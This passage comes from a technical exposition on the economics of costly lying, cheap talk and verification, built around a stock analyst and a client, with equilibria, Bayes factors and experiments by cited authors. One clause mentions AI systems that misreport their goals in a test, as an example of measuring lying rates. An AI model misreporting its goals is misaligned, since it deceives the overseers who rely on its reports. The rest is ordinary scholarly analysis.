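Kartik assumes that each further step away from the truth costs more than the last, and he calls this assumption substantive. The fixed lying cost c shows why it matters so much. If c is at least b², everyone can tell the truth in equilibrium, as on an open-ended scale.

At b = 0.5, that requires c = 0.25. Under Kartik's quadratic cost with k = 0.25, the largest possible lie, calling a worthless stock perfect, also costs 0.25. Yet the fixed cost can sustain complete honesty, while under the quadratic cost the client learns nothing. They differ because of small lies. Overstating by 0.1 costs the analyst 0.25 under the fixed cost and 0.0025 under the quadratic one. A cost proportional to the lie would also sustain honesty if it were at least 2b per unit of exaggeration. Kartik's result that the client can never identify every type therefore requires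 the smallest lies to cost almost nothing.

The pattern of informative low claims and a vague top claim may not hold for other costs either. Bertomeu reports that in Caskey's 2026 analysis of penalties with an upper limit, the *low* types can pool. That is plausible, because a ceiling on claims leaves the best types with the least to gain from lying. In Bertomeu's own model, which has private reference points, some pooling remains at the ends of the scale, but the gap of unused claims in between disappears.

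How much gets through also depends on which claim has the lowest lying cost. When the cost comes from the chance that a client is credulous, each analyst's lowest-cost claim is t + b, or the top of the scale if that is lower. At b = 0.5, the top rating is the lowest-cost claim for every stock above 0.5. A sophisticated client in Kartik's equilibria cannot tell those stocks apart, however likely credulity is, so reports remove at most 87.5% of his uncertainty. At b = 1, the top rating is the lowest-cost claim for every stock, and he learns nothing. A penalty for false statements has no such limit, because a high enough k brings reports close to the truth at any bias.

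The ceiling matters only if the best types need to claim more than it allows. Suppose no stock can be better than 1 but the rating scale runs to 1.5. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, the analyst with the best stock needs to overstate by only 0.47, so every analyst's claim fits on the scale and full revelation is possible again. At k = 0.1 she would need to overstate by 2.5, and the scale would have to reach 3.5. Extra room at the top of a scale therefore helps when the lying cost is fairly high, but soon stops helping as that cost falls.

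### How much depends on the choice of equilibrium

Kartik does not rule out equilibria of other forms, but he concludes that no equilibrium identifies every type when telling the truth has the lowest cost for each type. He also concludes that every equilibrium is close to the truth when k is large enough. For intermediate costs, the result that low types separate and high types share the top claim depends on how the client interprets claims he did not expect.

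Suppose analysts with stocks between 0.4 and 0.6 all claimed 0.8. Kartik shows that the claims just above 0.8 would then go unused. He adapts a criterion by Douglas Bernheim and Sergei Severinov, under which the client attributes an unexpected claim to the type with the most to gain from it, provided that higher claims never bring lower actions. Here that type is 0.6. An analyst with a stock just below 0.6 could therefore claim 0.81 instead of 0.8 and raise the client's action from 0.5 to 0.6 at almost no extra lying cost, so the pool would break up. Analysts pooled at the top rating cannot do this because they have no higher claim to make. At least one equilibrium always meets the criterion, and every equilibrium that does has Kartik's form, except perhaps for the behaviour of the cutoff type.

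The criterion is reasonable, but if a client took an unexpected claim of 0.81 as a bad sign, analysts could pool below the top of the scale. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (Yan, 2026) has a case of pooling below the top. Bidders tell a seller how much they value an item before she decides whether to hold an auction, and lying has a small cost. Bidders below a threshold report their true values, and all those above it claim the threshold value. A higher claim would make the seller think the bidder has the highest possible value, which the bidder wants to avoid. High types pool at the point where claiming more stops helping them, and for a stock analyst with a large bias that point is the top of the scale.

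The finding that ratings convey nothing when lying costs are mild and b = 0.5 seems to hold even without the criterion used to derive it. Take any equilibrium in which better stocks never get lower ratings and the best stocks, a share p of the total, share one message. The lowest type in that pool gains at least p/2 − p²/4 from sending the shared message rather than the next one down, while its lying cost rises by at most kp². If k is at most 0.25, the gain exceeds the added cost for every p below 1, so lower types would keep joining until the pool covered the whole scale.

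### Asking the expert or letting her decide

Instead of asking the analyst for advice, the client could let her choose the action. She would choose t + b, so he would lose b² every time. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in the example with equally likely types and squared losses, the client does better by delegating than by relying on cheap talk whenever cheap talk can convey anything. At b = 0.1, he loses 0.01 by delegating and expects to lose 0.031 by relying on cheap talk. The relative advantage of delegating is even larger for very small biases, because the expected loss under cheap talk is about b/3, which shrinks much more slowly than b².

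Kartik finds that lying costs reverse this. If k is at least ¼, the client does better by asking than by delegating, whatever the bias. For small biases, this is because there is an equilibrium with a single pool, which is never wider than 4b. In a wider pool, the average type would be more than 2b above the lowest member. She wants an action only b above her own type, so she would rather let the client identify her. The client's expected loss is therefore at most (4b)³/12, which is less than b² whenever b is below 3/16.

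For biases above about 0.29, asking is better for the client even if he learns nothing, because his loss from acting on the average is only 1/12. Between those two ranges, Kartik proves that some finite k is enough, but the figure of ¼ comes from numerical calculations.

At b = 0.1 and k = 0.25, the client expects to lose about 0.0045 by asking, less than half of what he would lose by delegating. When lying costs are lower, delegating may still be better. In the equilibrium with k = 0.05 described above, he expects to lose about 0.02 by asking, more than he would by letting the analyst decide.

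## What if the question is yes or no, and senders differ in how much lying costs them?

A client may want to know only whether a stock is good or bad. An analyst with a bad stock can then lie only by calling it good, so she can't choose how much to exaggerate. How much the client learns from "good" depends on how many analysts with bad stocks would tell that lie, which depends on how the cost of lying varies among them.

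Suppose half of all stocks are good, and every analyst wants her client to think that her stock is good. She gains g if the client is certain that it is, and g × p if he believes it with probability p. Calling a bad stock "good" costs her a fixed amount c. An analyst with a good stock always says "good", which is both true and profitable, so a client who hears "bad" knows that the stock is bad. If lying were free, everyone would say "good" and the client would learn nothing.

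### One known cost

If lying costs every analyst the same amount c and the client knows it, either all analysts with a bad stock lie or none do, except when c is between g/2 and g. When c is at least g, nobody lies, even to a client who would believe her, so every statement is true. When c is at most g/2, every analyst with a bad stock lies. The client then learns nothing from "good" and stays at p = ½, which is still worth g/2 to the analyst, at least the cost of the lie.

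When the cost of lying, c, is between g/2 and g, some analysts with bad stocks lie and others don't. At c = 0.75g, a third of the analysts with bad stocks lie, a client who hears "good" is 75% sure the stock is good, and the gain from lying equals its cost. As c rises from g/2 to g, the client goes from learning nothing to knowing whether the stock is good.

A yes-or-no question allows only one size of lie, so it doesn't matter whether the cost of lying is fixed or grows with the lie. It also rules out the tiny, nearly costless overstatements that exaggeration began with on a fine scale.

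### What the word "good" is worth

A *Bayes factor* is the number by which a report multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another. If all analysts with good stocks say "good", and a share q of those with bad stocks say it too, the Bayes factor of the statement is 1/q. Suppose a client thinks one stock in ten is good, so the odds are 1:9, and a quarter of analysts with bad stocks would lie. Hearing "good" multiplies the odds by 4, to 4:9, so the client should now believe the stock is good with a probability of about 31%.

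The share q describes only the analysts with bad stocks, so it is easy to misjudge from figures for all analysts. Suppose 60% of all analysts would never lie. If their scruples are unrelated to the stocks they cover, 40% of those with bad stocks lie and the Bayes factor is 2.5. But scrupulous analysts may avoid covering bad stocks. If every analyst with a good stock is scrupulous and only 20% of those with bad stocks are, the overall figure is still 60%, but q is 0.8 and the Bayes factor is only 1.25. Similarly, the share of people who lie in an experiment, or of AI systems that misreport their goals in a test, is useful for estimating q only if it is measured among senders with something to hide.

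### When the cost differs from one analyst to the next

Now let the lying cost differ between analysts, with every value between 0 and C equally likely whatever the stock, and suppose the client can't see it. An analyst with a bad stock lies if her own cost is below g × p. The client's belief in turn depends on how many lie: when he hears "good", p = 1/(1 + q). The share who lie is therefore q = (g/C)/(1 + q), as long as this does not exceed 1, which gives

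q = (√(1 + 4g/C) − 1)/2.

We assume an even spread of costs to keep the arithmetic simple, so the figures below are only an illustration. The last column shows what would happen if every analyst had the average cost, C/2, and the client knew it.

| g/C | Share of analysts with bad stocks who lie (q) | Bayes factor of "good" | Client's belief after "good" | If all had the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
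| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10.9 | 92% | everyone is truthful |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 73% | everyone is truthful |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 62% | client learns nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | client learns nothing |

Because analysts differ in how much lying costs them, the change is gradual rather than sudden. Some find lying easy enough to do it even when the average cost is high. A few find it especially hard, which can preserve some information when the average cost is lower. Communication ends only when C falls to g/2, where even the most reluctant analyst finds the lie worthwhile.

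The client's scepticism also limits lying. At g/C = 1, every analyst with a bad stock would lie if the client believed everything. But if they all lied, his belief that a recommended stock is good would fall to ½, and only half of them would find lying worthwhile. If only half lied, his belief would rise to ⅔, and so would the share who lie. These swings shrink until 62% lie and he is 62% sure that a recommended stock is good.

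The Bayes factor therefore also depends on how many stocks are good, and hearing "good" is weaker evidence when clients already expect it. At g/C = 0.5, the Bayes factor is 2.7 when half of all stocks are good. If 90% are good, a client who hears "good" is nearly certain it is true, so analysts gain more from lying, 47% of those with bad stocks lie, and the Bayes factor falls to 2.1. If only 10% are good, 19% of analysts with bad stocks lie and the Bayes factor rises to 5.4.

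### When the client can only buy or refuse

So far the analyst has gained a little from every increase in the client's belief. But when the client has to buy or refuse, a small change in his belief may not affect his decision. Suppose that he buys only if he is at least 75% sure the stock is good, that a purchase is worth g to the analyst, and that every analyst has the same lying cost c, between zero and g.

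Analysts with bad stocks can't all lie in equilibrium, because the client would then never buy and lying would gain them nothing. They can't all be honest either, because he would then always buy and they would all want to lie. In equilibrium, a third of them lie, so a client who hears "good" is 75% sure that the stock is good. He then buys with probability c/g, which makes the expected gain from lying equal to its cost. The Bayes factor is 3 however small c is, but if c is 1% of g, the client buys only 1% of the time when he hears "good". Even when he buys, he gains nothing on average, because at 75% he is indifferent between buying and refusing.

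The size of the lie matters again if quality varies along a scale, even though the decision is still yes or no. In *Biased experts, costly lies, and binary decisions*, Hodler, Loertscher and Rohner (2010) study an expert who wants the same decision whatever the facts are, and whose lying cost rises with the size of the lie. In equilibrium, the expert reveals the facts over some ranges and sends the same report for different facts over others. The decision maker sometimes chooses what the expert wants when she would have refused had she known the facts.

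A version of the analyst example shows how this can happen. The stock's quality t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the client buys only if he expects a quality of at least 0.75. A purchase is worth 1 to the analyst, and claiming m costs her k(m − t)². At k = 16, no lie larger than 0.25 is worth telling. In one equilibrium, all analysts with stocks between 0.625 and 0.875 claim 0.875. The average quality in this pool is 0.75, so the client is just willing to buy. All other analysts tell the truth, and of these, only the ones with stocks above 0.875 make a sale. An analyst in the pool can't gain by claiming slightly less, because the client would assume her stock was the worst in the pool and refuse to buy. The client therefore buys stocks between 0.625 and 0.75 that he would refuse if he knew their quality.

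When k is below 4, the analyst would tell such large lies that too many poor stocks would get the top claim if the client always bought on hearing it. Instead, the analyst makes the top claim about the best half of stocks, and the client buys with probability k/4 when he hears it. For several values of k, the table shows the equilibrium of this kind in which the client buys most often.

| Cost intensity k | How often the client buys | His gain, as a share of what full information would give him |
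|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 16 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 30% | 96% |
| lying impossible | 25% | 100% |

Purchases first rise with the lying cost and then fall. Hodler, Loertscher and Rohner (2014), in *Persuasion, binary choice, and the costs of dishonesty*, prove that the expert's chance of persuading the decision maker is likewise a hump-shaped function of the cost of dishonesty. If the cost is too low, the client doesn't believe the analyst, and if it is too high, she can't exploit his belief. In the example, purchases peak at 50%, the most that any analyst could achieve with a client who reads her correctly, because the best half of stocks average exactly 0.75. At k = 4, she gains 0.33 on average after subtracting her lying costs, compared with 0.25 if she could not lie at all.

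A mild lying cost therefore helps this analyst a lot but doesn't help her client. Up to k = 4, he learns something from her claims, but every purchase he makes only breaks even on average.

With a fixed cost of lying c in the same example, an analyst whose stock is worth 0.74 is exactly as tempted to lie as one whose stock is worthless. If c is at least 1, nobody lies and the client gets the full value of the information. For any lower c, enough analysts lie that the client gains nothing. A cost that grows with the size of the lie first deters the analysts with the least valuable stocks, so the remaining liars have stocks that nearly qualify. When k is high, their lies do the client little harm.

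### A few honest senders

An honest sender in effect has an unlimited lying cost. If a share h of analysts with bad stocks would never lie, the Bayes factor of "good" is at least 1/(1 − h), however tempting the lie is to the rest. This minimum is 2 if h is 50%, but only about 1.01 if h is 1%.

A small share of honest senders can have a much larger effect in Crawford and Sobel's game, where sender and receiver partly agree. If there is also a slight chance that the receiver believes every message, the presence of honest senders can select the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, as a vanishing lying cost can. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) finds that the other senders then exaggerate and cluster on the same messages, and that they use only the highest messages as the share of honest senders and the chance of a naive receiver shrink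 to zero.

The honest senders do not supply that information themselves. When every analyst wants the client to believe that her stock is good, cheap talk has no informative equilibrium to select, so the honest senders do not help in that way.

Chen also finds that a sophisticated receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. Chen and colleagues explain that the possibility that the sender is honest can cause this even if dishonest senders with higher types never make lower claims.

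### When lying costs slightly more for bad types

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, argue that very small differences in cost can make messages somewhat informative even when every sender wants the same response. In their model, members of two groups meet and choose simultaneously between peace and attack. Some groups always attack. Members of normal groups prefer peace if they are confident enough that the other side will choose it too. Before they choose, one of the two can send a message. Every type of sender wants the other side to choose peace, so free messages convey nothing.

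They then give the peaceful message a tiny cost, which is lowest for a normal sender whose last encounter seemed peaceful, higher for a normal sender whose last encounter was alarming, and at least as high again for a member of a group that always attacks. In their proposed equilibrium, only the first type sends the peaceful message, and the receiver sometimes holds back in response, with a probability proportional to the alarmed sender's cost. For example, if that cost is 0.01, the gain from attacking someone who holds back is 0.5, and the alarmed sender thinks the other side is equally likely to be normal or not, then the receiver holds back 4% of the time.

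The proof has two gaps. It assumes that a sender who always attacks is at least as pessimistic about the other side as an alarmed normal sender, but in the model the alarmed sender is more pessimistic. More seriously, if the receiver holds back so rarely, even the sender of a peaceful message does better by attacking, and a receiver who foresaw this would never hold back.

The analyst's game avoids the second problem because the stock's quality is fixed before she speaks, so the client's distrust cannot change it. When the client buys only if he is 75% sure, a tiny lying cost makes her statement informative, but his response shrinks in proportion as the cost gets smaller.

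### When the sender has a record

A sender who gives advice repeatedly can also gain or lose a reputation. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a sender who advises a new receiver in every period. Suppose each investment has a 0.3 probability of being good. An adviser learns whether it is good, then recommends it or advises against it. The client has seen all her past advice and how each investment turned out, and he invests if he thinks this one is at least as likely to be good as bad. The adviser gains 1 whenever a client invests and loses c whenever her advice is false. Her cost c never changes, and only she knows it. It is below 1, so she would recommend even a bad investment to a client who took her at her word.

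If clients knew her cost, she could not average more than 0.3 per period, however patient she was. That is exactly what she would get by always telling the truth to clients who trusted her. When her cost is private, the best average that a very patient adviser can approach is

r × [1 + (c₁ − c)/(2r + c₁(1 − 2r))],

where r is the chance that an investment is good and c₁ is the highest lying cost that clients think she might have. With r = 0.3, c = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.8, this is about 0.50. As c₁ approaches 1, it rises to 0.54, which is what she would get if she could commit in advance to a rule about how often to lie.

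She earns the extra 0.20 by passing for an adviser whose lying cost is 0.8. If she is patient enough, this works as long as clients assign some positive probability, however small, to her being such an adviser. An adviser whose cost really is 0.8 can't earn more than 0.3, because no adviser has a higher cost for her to imitate.

Each lie is evidence that lying costs her little, so it is not obvious how this can last. In Pei's equilibrium, the adviser's reputation falls when she recommends a bad investment and rises when she advises against one. She lies without fail only when clients are almost certain that she has the highest cost, and then rebuilds her reputation with honest advice. She can do this because advisers with the highest cost sometimes lie too. If they never did, a single lie would show that she isn't one of them, and from then on she could average no more than 0.3.

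Clients who trust the adviser will tolerate lies about at most three in seven of the bad investments, and they stop investing if she lies more often. At that rate, the Bayes factor of a recommendation is 7/3, which offsets the initial odds of 7 to 3 against the investment. Clients who follow her advice then gain as often as they lose. Her advice is therefore worth nothing to them on average when she does as well as she can, even though they can check every past recommendation.

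Clients learn to predict her behaviour from her record. Pei proves a limit, independent of her patience, on the expected number of periods in which their forecasts are badly wrong. But they may never learn what lying costs her, because in some phases of the equilibrium all advisers behave alike, whatever their lying costs.

Some advisers may have a lying cost above 1, so they prefer to tell the truth even to a client who would believe a lie. Other advisers can imitate them as cover for lying, but only if these scrupulous advisers sometimes lie too. Scrupulous advisers whose lying cost is above 2 would lose by lying as often as the others need. If clients think that only one scrupulous type is possible, the other advisers can get as much as they would with commitment only if that type's lying cost is between 1 and 2.

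Adding a more scrupulous type can hurt the liars. If the only scrupulous type has a lying cost of 1.5, the liars can do as well as they would with commitment, but not if clients also consider a cost of 5 possible. An adviser with a cost of 1.5 can then imitate the stricter type, so she is no longer willing to lie often enough to give the others cover. The published version, *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023), also gives conditions under which a patient sender can do as well as one who can commit.

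These results describe the best the adviser can hope for, and other equilibria may be worse for her. They also depend on clients finding out each time whether her advice was true. Otherwise, her past advice would not show them how willing she is to lie.

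## What if lying is costly only because it may be caught?

A penalty for lying usually takes effect only if someone checks the claim. If the client decides whether to check, the chance of detection depends on how much he suspects the analyst, and his suspicion depends on how often analysts lie. The cost of lying is then determined within the game, and heavier penalties may not reduce lying.

### A game of checking

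Suppose again that a stock is either good or bad. An analyst with a bad stock gains nothing by admitting it. If she calls it "good", she gains g when the client doesn't detect the lie and loses P when he does. The client can check any claim at a cost of v, and checking always shows whether the claim is true. If he acts on a false claim without checking, he loses L.

If the client checks a share x of claims, an analyst who lies gains (1 − x)g − xP on average, which is zero at x = g/(g + P). If the client checks less often than that, every analyst with a bad stock lies, and if he checks more often, none does. If a share f of "good" claims are false, a check costs the client v and saves him fL on average, so he gains by checking only if f is above v/L.

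If analysts never lied, the client would stop checking, and then they would all lie. If they all lied, he would check everything, and they would stop. In equilibrium, he checks a share g/(g + P) of claims, and a share v/L of claims are false. With v = 1 and L = 20, 5% of "good" claims stay false however large the penalty is. For g = 1, the results are:

| Penalty P | Claims the client checks | "Good" claims that are false | "Good" claims that are false and go undetected |
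|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 5% | 4.95% |

Suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 9. Analysts stop lying at first, because the client still checks 20% of claims. But he then finds no lies, so he cuts back, and once he checks fewer than 10% of claims, lying is profitable again. It spreads until 5% of claims are false and checking is worth its cost again. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gives the general principle that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Heavier penalties therefore reduce checking but not lying. They don't help the client either, since his expected loss is 1 per claim in every row, but cheaper checks would help him.

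A mild aversion to lying reduces false claims no more than a penalty does. If lying also costs the analyst a fixed amount c smaller than g, the client needs to check only a share (g − c)/(g + P) of claims to make lying unattractive. He checks less, and 5% of claims are still false.

This mixed outcome requires a positive penalty and a check that costs less than the loss it could prevent, so v must be below L. More than a share v/L of stocks must also be bad. If only 3% are bad, the client won't check even if every analyst lies, so they all say "good" and he learns nothing. (He must also gain enough from a good stock, slightly more than 1 in this example, that he doesn't simply ignore the analyst.)

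When these conditions hold, a client who hears "good" is 95% sure the stock is good, whatever share of stocks is bad. The Bayes factor therefore depends on that share. If half of all stocks are bad, one in 19 analysts with a bad stock lies, and the Bayes factor is 19. If only 10% are bad, 47% of analysts with a bad stock lie, and the Bayes factor is 2.1.

The client would do much better if he could commit to a checking rate. At P = 9, checking slightly more than 10% of claims would stop all lying, at an average cost of about 0.1 per claim instead of 1. A heavier penalty would then help him, because he could check less. But once every analyst is honest, each check wastes money, so he is tempted to skip it.

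### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the same logic, which they credit to George Tsebelis, with theft instead of lying. In their experiment, 196 people played 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. A theft gained 5 points, and an inspector could give up 5 points to check for a theft and earn 10 if there had been one. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. A caught thief kept the 5 points, so the predicted inspection rate was 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The predicted theft rate was 50% under both penalties.

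Inspections fell, but by much less than predicted. Typical rates were 48% to 64% under the low penalty and 31% to 56% under the high one. Thefts also fell, from 54% to 72% under the low penalty to 33% to 52% under the high one, although the theory predicted no change. Rauhut and Junker could reproduce this pattern in simulations if they treated about half of each decision as random noise.

Heavier penalties may therefore deter liars in practice, because inspectors cut back on checks less than they would in theory. This is a weaker basis for deterrence than it looks, since it depends on inspectors continuing to make checks they would do better to skip.

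### When the only penalty is disbelief

Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, studies a sender who pays no fine when the receiver catches her lying. She wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible, whatever her type, and he wants it to match her type. After hearing her claim, he can pay a cost that only he knows to learn whether it is true. If the claim is false, the check does not tell him her type. In one of Shaver's examples, a legislator can look up the studies a lobbyist cites. He can find out whether she described them correctly, but not whether her policy will work.

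Whenever messages affect the receiver's action in equilibrium, there is a threshold equal to the average action a liar can expect. Types above this threshold tell the truth, and types below it imitate them. Except in a borderline case, liars make every claim that honest senders make, and the receiver sometimes checks each claim. If a claim were always true, the receiver would have no reason to check it, and liars would switch to it. Shaver assumes that all lying types choose among lies in the same way and that the receiver believes any claim he did not expect.

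For example, suppose stocks are equally likely to be worth 0, ½ or 1, and the client's cost of checking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in the same units as his squared error. Solving Shaver's conditions gives an equilibrium in which analysts with worthless stocks always lie, claiming a value of 1 about 83% of the time and ½ otherwise. A client who hears "1" checks about a quarter of the time, and if he doesn't check, he acts as if the stock is worth 0.55.

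An analyst whose stock is worth ½ can expect an action of about 0.43 if she tells the truth. If she claimed 1 and the client didn't check, she would get 0.55. If he did check, he would take her for one of the liars, whose stocks are all worthless, and choose 0. Lying would give her about 0.41 on average, so she tells the truth. Shaver calls this an endogenous cost of lying. Analysts with worthless stocks don't face this cost, because they get 0 whether they are caught lying or tell the truth.

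Checking therefore helps the receiver in two ways. It removes some of his uncertainty by showing him whether a particular claim is true (the *informational effect*). It also leads middling types to be honest, because they fear that he will mistake them for the worst types (the *deterrence effect*).

Stronger deterrence can leave more for a check to reveal. Suppose the middle stock is worth ⅓ instead of ½ and the highest possible checking cost is just below 0.75. The middle type is then honest in one equilibrium and lies in another. Checking every claim would reduce the client's expected squared error by about 0.167 in the first and 0.154 in the second. Fewer types lie in the first, but all the lies are about worthless stocks, so the client learns more by catching them.

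Shaver also finds that as checks become nearly free, the receiver checks almost every claim but the lowest type still lies. In the checking game, the share of false claims falls to zero along with v because that game has a penalty P, without which the lowest type has no reason to stop lying. As checks become very expensive, communication becomes less informative and the outcome approaches cheap talk.

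### When everyone knows what a check costs

Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, use nearly the same game, but both parties know the cost of a check, and the sender can make vague claims. In one of their examples, the sender's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a check costs 25/288 (about 0.087). Senders with types above ½ truthfully say so, those below ¼ falsely make the same claim, and the rest truthfully say that their type is between ¼ and ½.

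A third of the claims to be above ½ are false, which is just enough to justify the cost of checking. The receiver chooses an action of 0.54 if he doesn't check and 0.125 if he catches a liar. The middle types get 0.375 for certain. If the sender cares only about the average action, the receiver checks 40% of the claims to be above ½, so that the average action after a lie is also 0.375.

The best equilibrium for the receiver also has three groups, but high types state their exact type. With a checking cost of 0.05, types below about 0.08 lie, types between about 0.08 and 0.52 make one vague claim that the receiver never checks, and higher types make precise, true claims. The receiver checks precise claims at random. Each lying type copies one honest type, and the lowest types tell the biggest lies. About 5% of senders who claim to be worth 1 are lying, and this share rises to half for the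 lowest claims that the receiver checks.

In this equilibrium, the receiver's gain comes entirely from deterrence. The information he gets from a check is worth exactly what the check costs, so he could skip any single check without loss. The threat of checks still separates the middle types from the high ones. In Shaver's model, the receiver also profits from the checks, because he checks only when his cost happens to be low.

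Sadakane and Tam find that the receiver does better if a check shows only whether the sender lied than if it reveals her type. If a check revealed her type, a sender would risk nothing by exaggerating, since the receiver would just treat her as her true type. Every sender would then exaggerate, and the receiver would have to check all of them or none. If each check cost 0.05, he would check everyone and lose 0.05 on average. With lie detection, he loses only 0.035, including the cost of his checks.

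The vague claim shared by the middling types depends on how the receiver interprets unexpected messages. Sadakane and Tam have the receiver assume that anyone who makes an unexpected claim is the lowest type. Shaver points out that if the receiver believed such claims instead, some middling types would state their exact type, and the middling types would no longer all make the same claim.

### An experiment with partial checks

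Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested how people behave when a receiver can check only part of a message. The experiment took place in Nottingham with 540 participants, who each played 30 rounds. The sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11 in half of the treatments, and at least 9 in the other half. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted the hand, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

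In some sessions the receiver saw no cards. In others he saw one, which either he or the sender chose. Seeing a card cost nothing.

| Good hand | Card the receiver sees | Correct decisions | Correct decisions in the receiver's best equilibrium | Bad hands that senders reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | none | 52% | 56% | 12% |
| 11 or more | receiver chooses | 78% | 81% | 19% |
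| 11 or more | sender chooses | 77% | 81% | 20% |
| 9 or more | none | 64% | 66% | 16% |
| 9 or more | receiver chooses | 87% | 89% | 19% |
| 9 or more | sender chooses | 83% | 89% | 23% |

Seeing one card greatly improved receivers' decisions but hardly reduced lying about bad hands, and none of the differences in truthfulness about these hands were statistically significant. Receivers gained mainly from what the card showed them. With a threshold of 11, receivers who could choose which card to see picked the one with the higher claimed value 65% of the time when the two claims differed. They found a false claim in 30% of the hands that senders had called good, and they rejected 95% of the hands in which they found one.

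The checking game predicts this when there is no penalty. Receivers also rejected more than 96% of the hands that senders admitted were bad, so a sender caught lying lost almost nothing. At P = 0, the checking rate needed to deter lying is g/(g + 0), or 100%.

Senders did change how they lied. When no cards were revealed, they reported 22% of bad hands as exactly 11, the minimum for a good hand. This rose to 42% when receivers chose which card to reveal and 35% when senders chose. Senders often reported their higher card truthfully and inflated the other, for example by reporting a 7 and a 2 as a 7 and a 4.

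Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), an earlier version of the paper, also tests simple rules for receivers against the senders' actual behaviour. A receiver who checked the higher claim, and accepted only if it was true and at least 7, would have made the right decision 84.8% of the time. The best possible response to each message would have been right 85.3% of the time, while receivers were right 78% of the time.

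The counts in that version imply that 76% of senders with bad hands, and almost all of those with good hands, said their hands were good. The claim therefore had a Bayes factor of only about 1.3, or about 2.8 if it survived a check of one card.

### When a chance of detection works like a fixed cost

If a lie comes to light with a fixed probability x, it earns the sender g − x(g + P) on average. She therefore behaves as though she had a fixed lying cost of c = x(g + P). With g = 1, P = 4 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, c is 0.5. When x is fixed, heavier penalties do reduce lying. Rauhut and Junker note that Gary Becker's economic model of crime treats the chance of detection as fixed. The assumption is reasonable if auditors follow a fixed rule, or if the truth comes out without anyone looking for it, as when a company publishes the profits that an analyst had forecast.

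The risk of being caught can't be modeled as a fixed lying cost when the receiver decides whether to check after hearing the claim. The receiver then adjusts the probability of checking, x, until x(g + P) = g, where g is the sender's gain from an undetected lie and P is the penalty for being caught. The expected cost of lying therefore always equals the gain.

Even if the penalty is the same for every lie, the expected cost rises with the size of the lie if receivers check bold claims more often or can spot large misstatements more easily. When the sender can choose among many possible claims on a scale, the cost can rise even if the probability of detection and the penalty are both constant, because a sender who would gain more from a larger lie also has more to lose if the receiver detects it.

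If the only penalty for being caught is disbelief, the expected cost of lying varies among senders even when the probability of detection is fixed. Sadakane and Tam describe a 2018 model of this kind by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which high and moderate types tell the truth while low types still pretend to be high. A moderate type loses a lot if she is caught, because the receiver then takes her for a low type, but the lowest type loses nothing. Similarly, in models of repeated play such as Pei's, a sender's loss from detection depends on how much reputation she has left.

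### Lies that nobody would believe

The sender's cost of lying can also depend on what the receiver believes, even if the receiver never checks the claim. In *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, Eilat and Neeman (2023) give the example of Alice, who is standing outdoors with Bob at midday and tells him it is midnight. This lie can't mislead a reasonable person, and Eilat and Neeman assume it costs her nothing.

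In their model, the sender bears a deception cost instead of a lying cost, equal to α times the distance between the belief her message creates and the belief the receiver should have formed in equilibrium. The cost therefore depends on what her messages usually mean, which may differ from their literal meaning. An analyst who exaggerates by exactly as much as her client expects bears no deception cost, whereas in Kartik's model she bears a lying cost even though the exaggeration fools nobody. A true statement would carry the same deception cost as an equally misleading false one.

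Eilat and Neeman apply this cost to the standard cheap-talk example, measuring distance by the difference in the client's average estimate. If α is at least 2b, the analyst can reveal everything. Below that, the cost works like a reduction of her bias from b to b − α/2. The reason is that a message that raises the client's estimate by some amount also raises her cost in proportion, which cancels part of her gain. With b = 0.5, her best equilibria are:

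| Deception cost α | Equivalent bias in cheap talk | Prior variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.25 or more | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 1 or more | none needed | 100% |

When the bias is large, a mild deception cost therefore doesn't make communication informative, and neither does a mild lying cost in Kartik's model. But the analyst never incurs the deception cost, because nobody deceives in equilibrium. A higher α only makes more of her promises credible, so it never hurts her in her best equilibrium, whereas a mild lying cost can.

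The client may not share the benefit. In another of Eilat and Neeman's examples, a third of stocks are good, the client buys if he is at least 50% sure that a stock is good, and a sale is worth 1 to the analyst. At α = 1, she can tell him the truth about every stock, because calling a bad one "good" would gain her 1 and cost her 1. At α = 2, she can do better by calling every good stock and half of the bad ones "good". When he hears "good", he is exactly 50% sure and buys, so she sells two thirds of all stocks instead of one third. She never departs from this code, because calling any other bad stock "good" would shift his belief by ½ and again cost her 1. Her advice is worth nothing to him, even though she deceives nobody by this standard.

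## What if the sender can mislead without lying, or the words fit the facts badly?

An analyst who finds lying costly can still keep quiet, or say something true that leaves the client with the wrong idea. A report can also be correct under accounting rules but of little use to the client, if the rules require a figure that describes the company badly. A penalty for false statements may then fail to address what the client cares about.

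### Silence and vague claims

Kartik extends his model to let the analyst withhold information. She can either claim a particular quality, at the usual lying cost, or say nothing, which is free whatever the stock's quality. He assumes that she always wants the client to think as highly of the stock as possible, which means a bias of at least 1 when quality is measured from 0 to 1.

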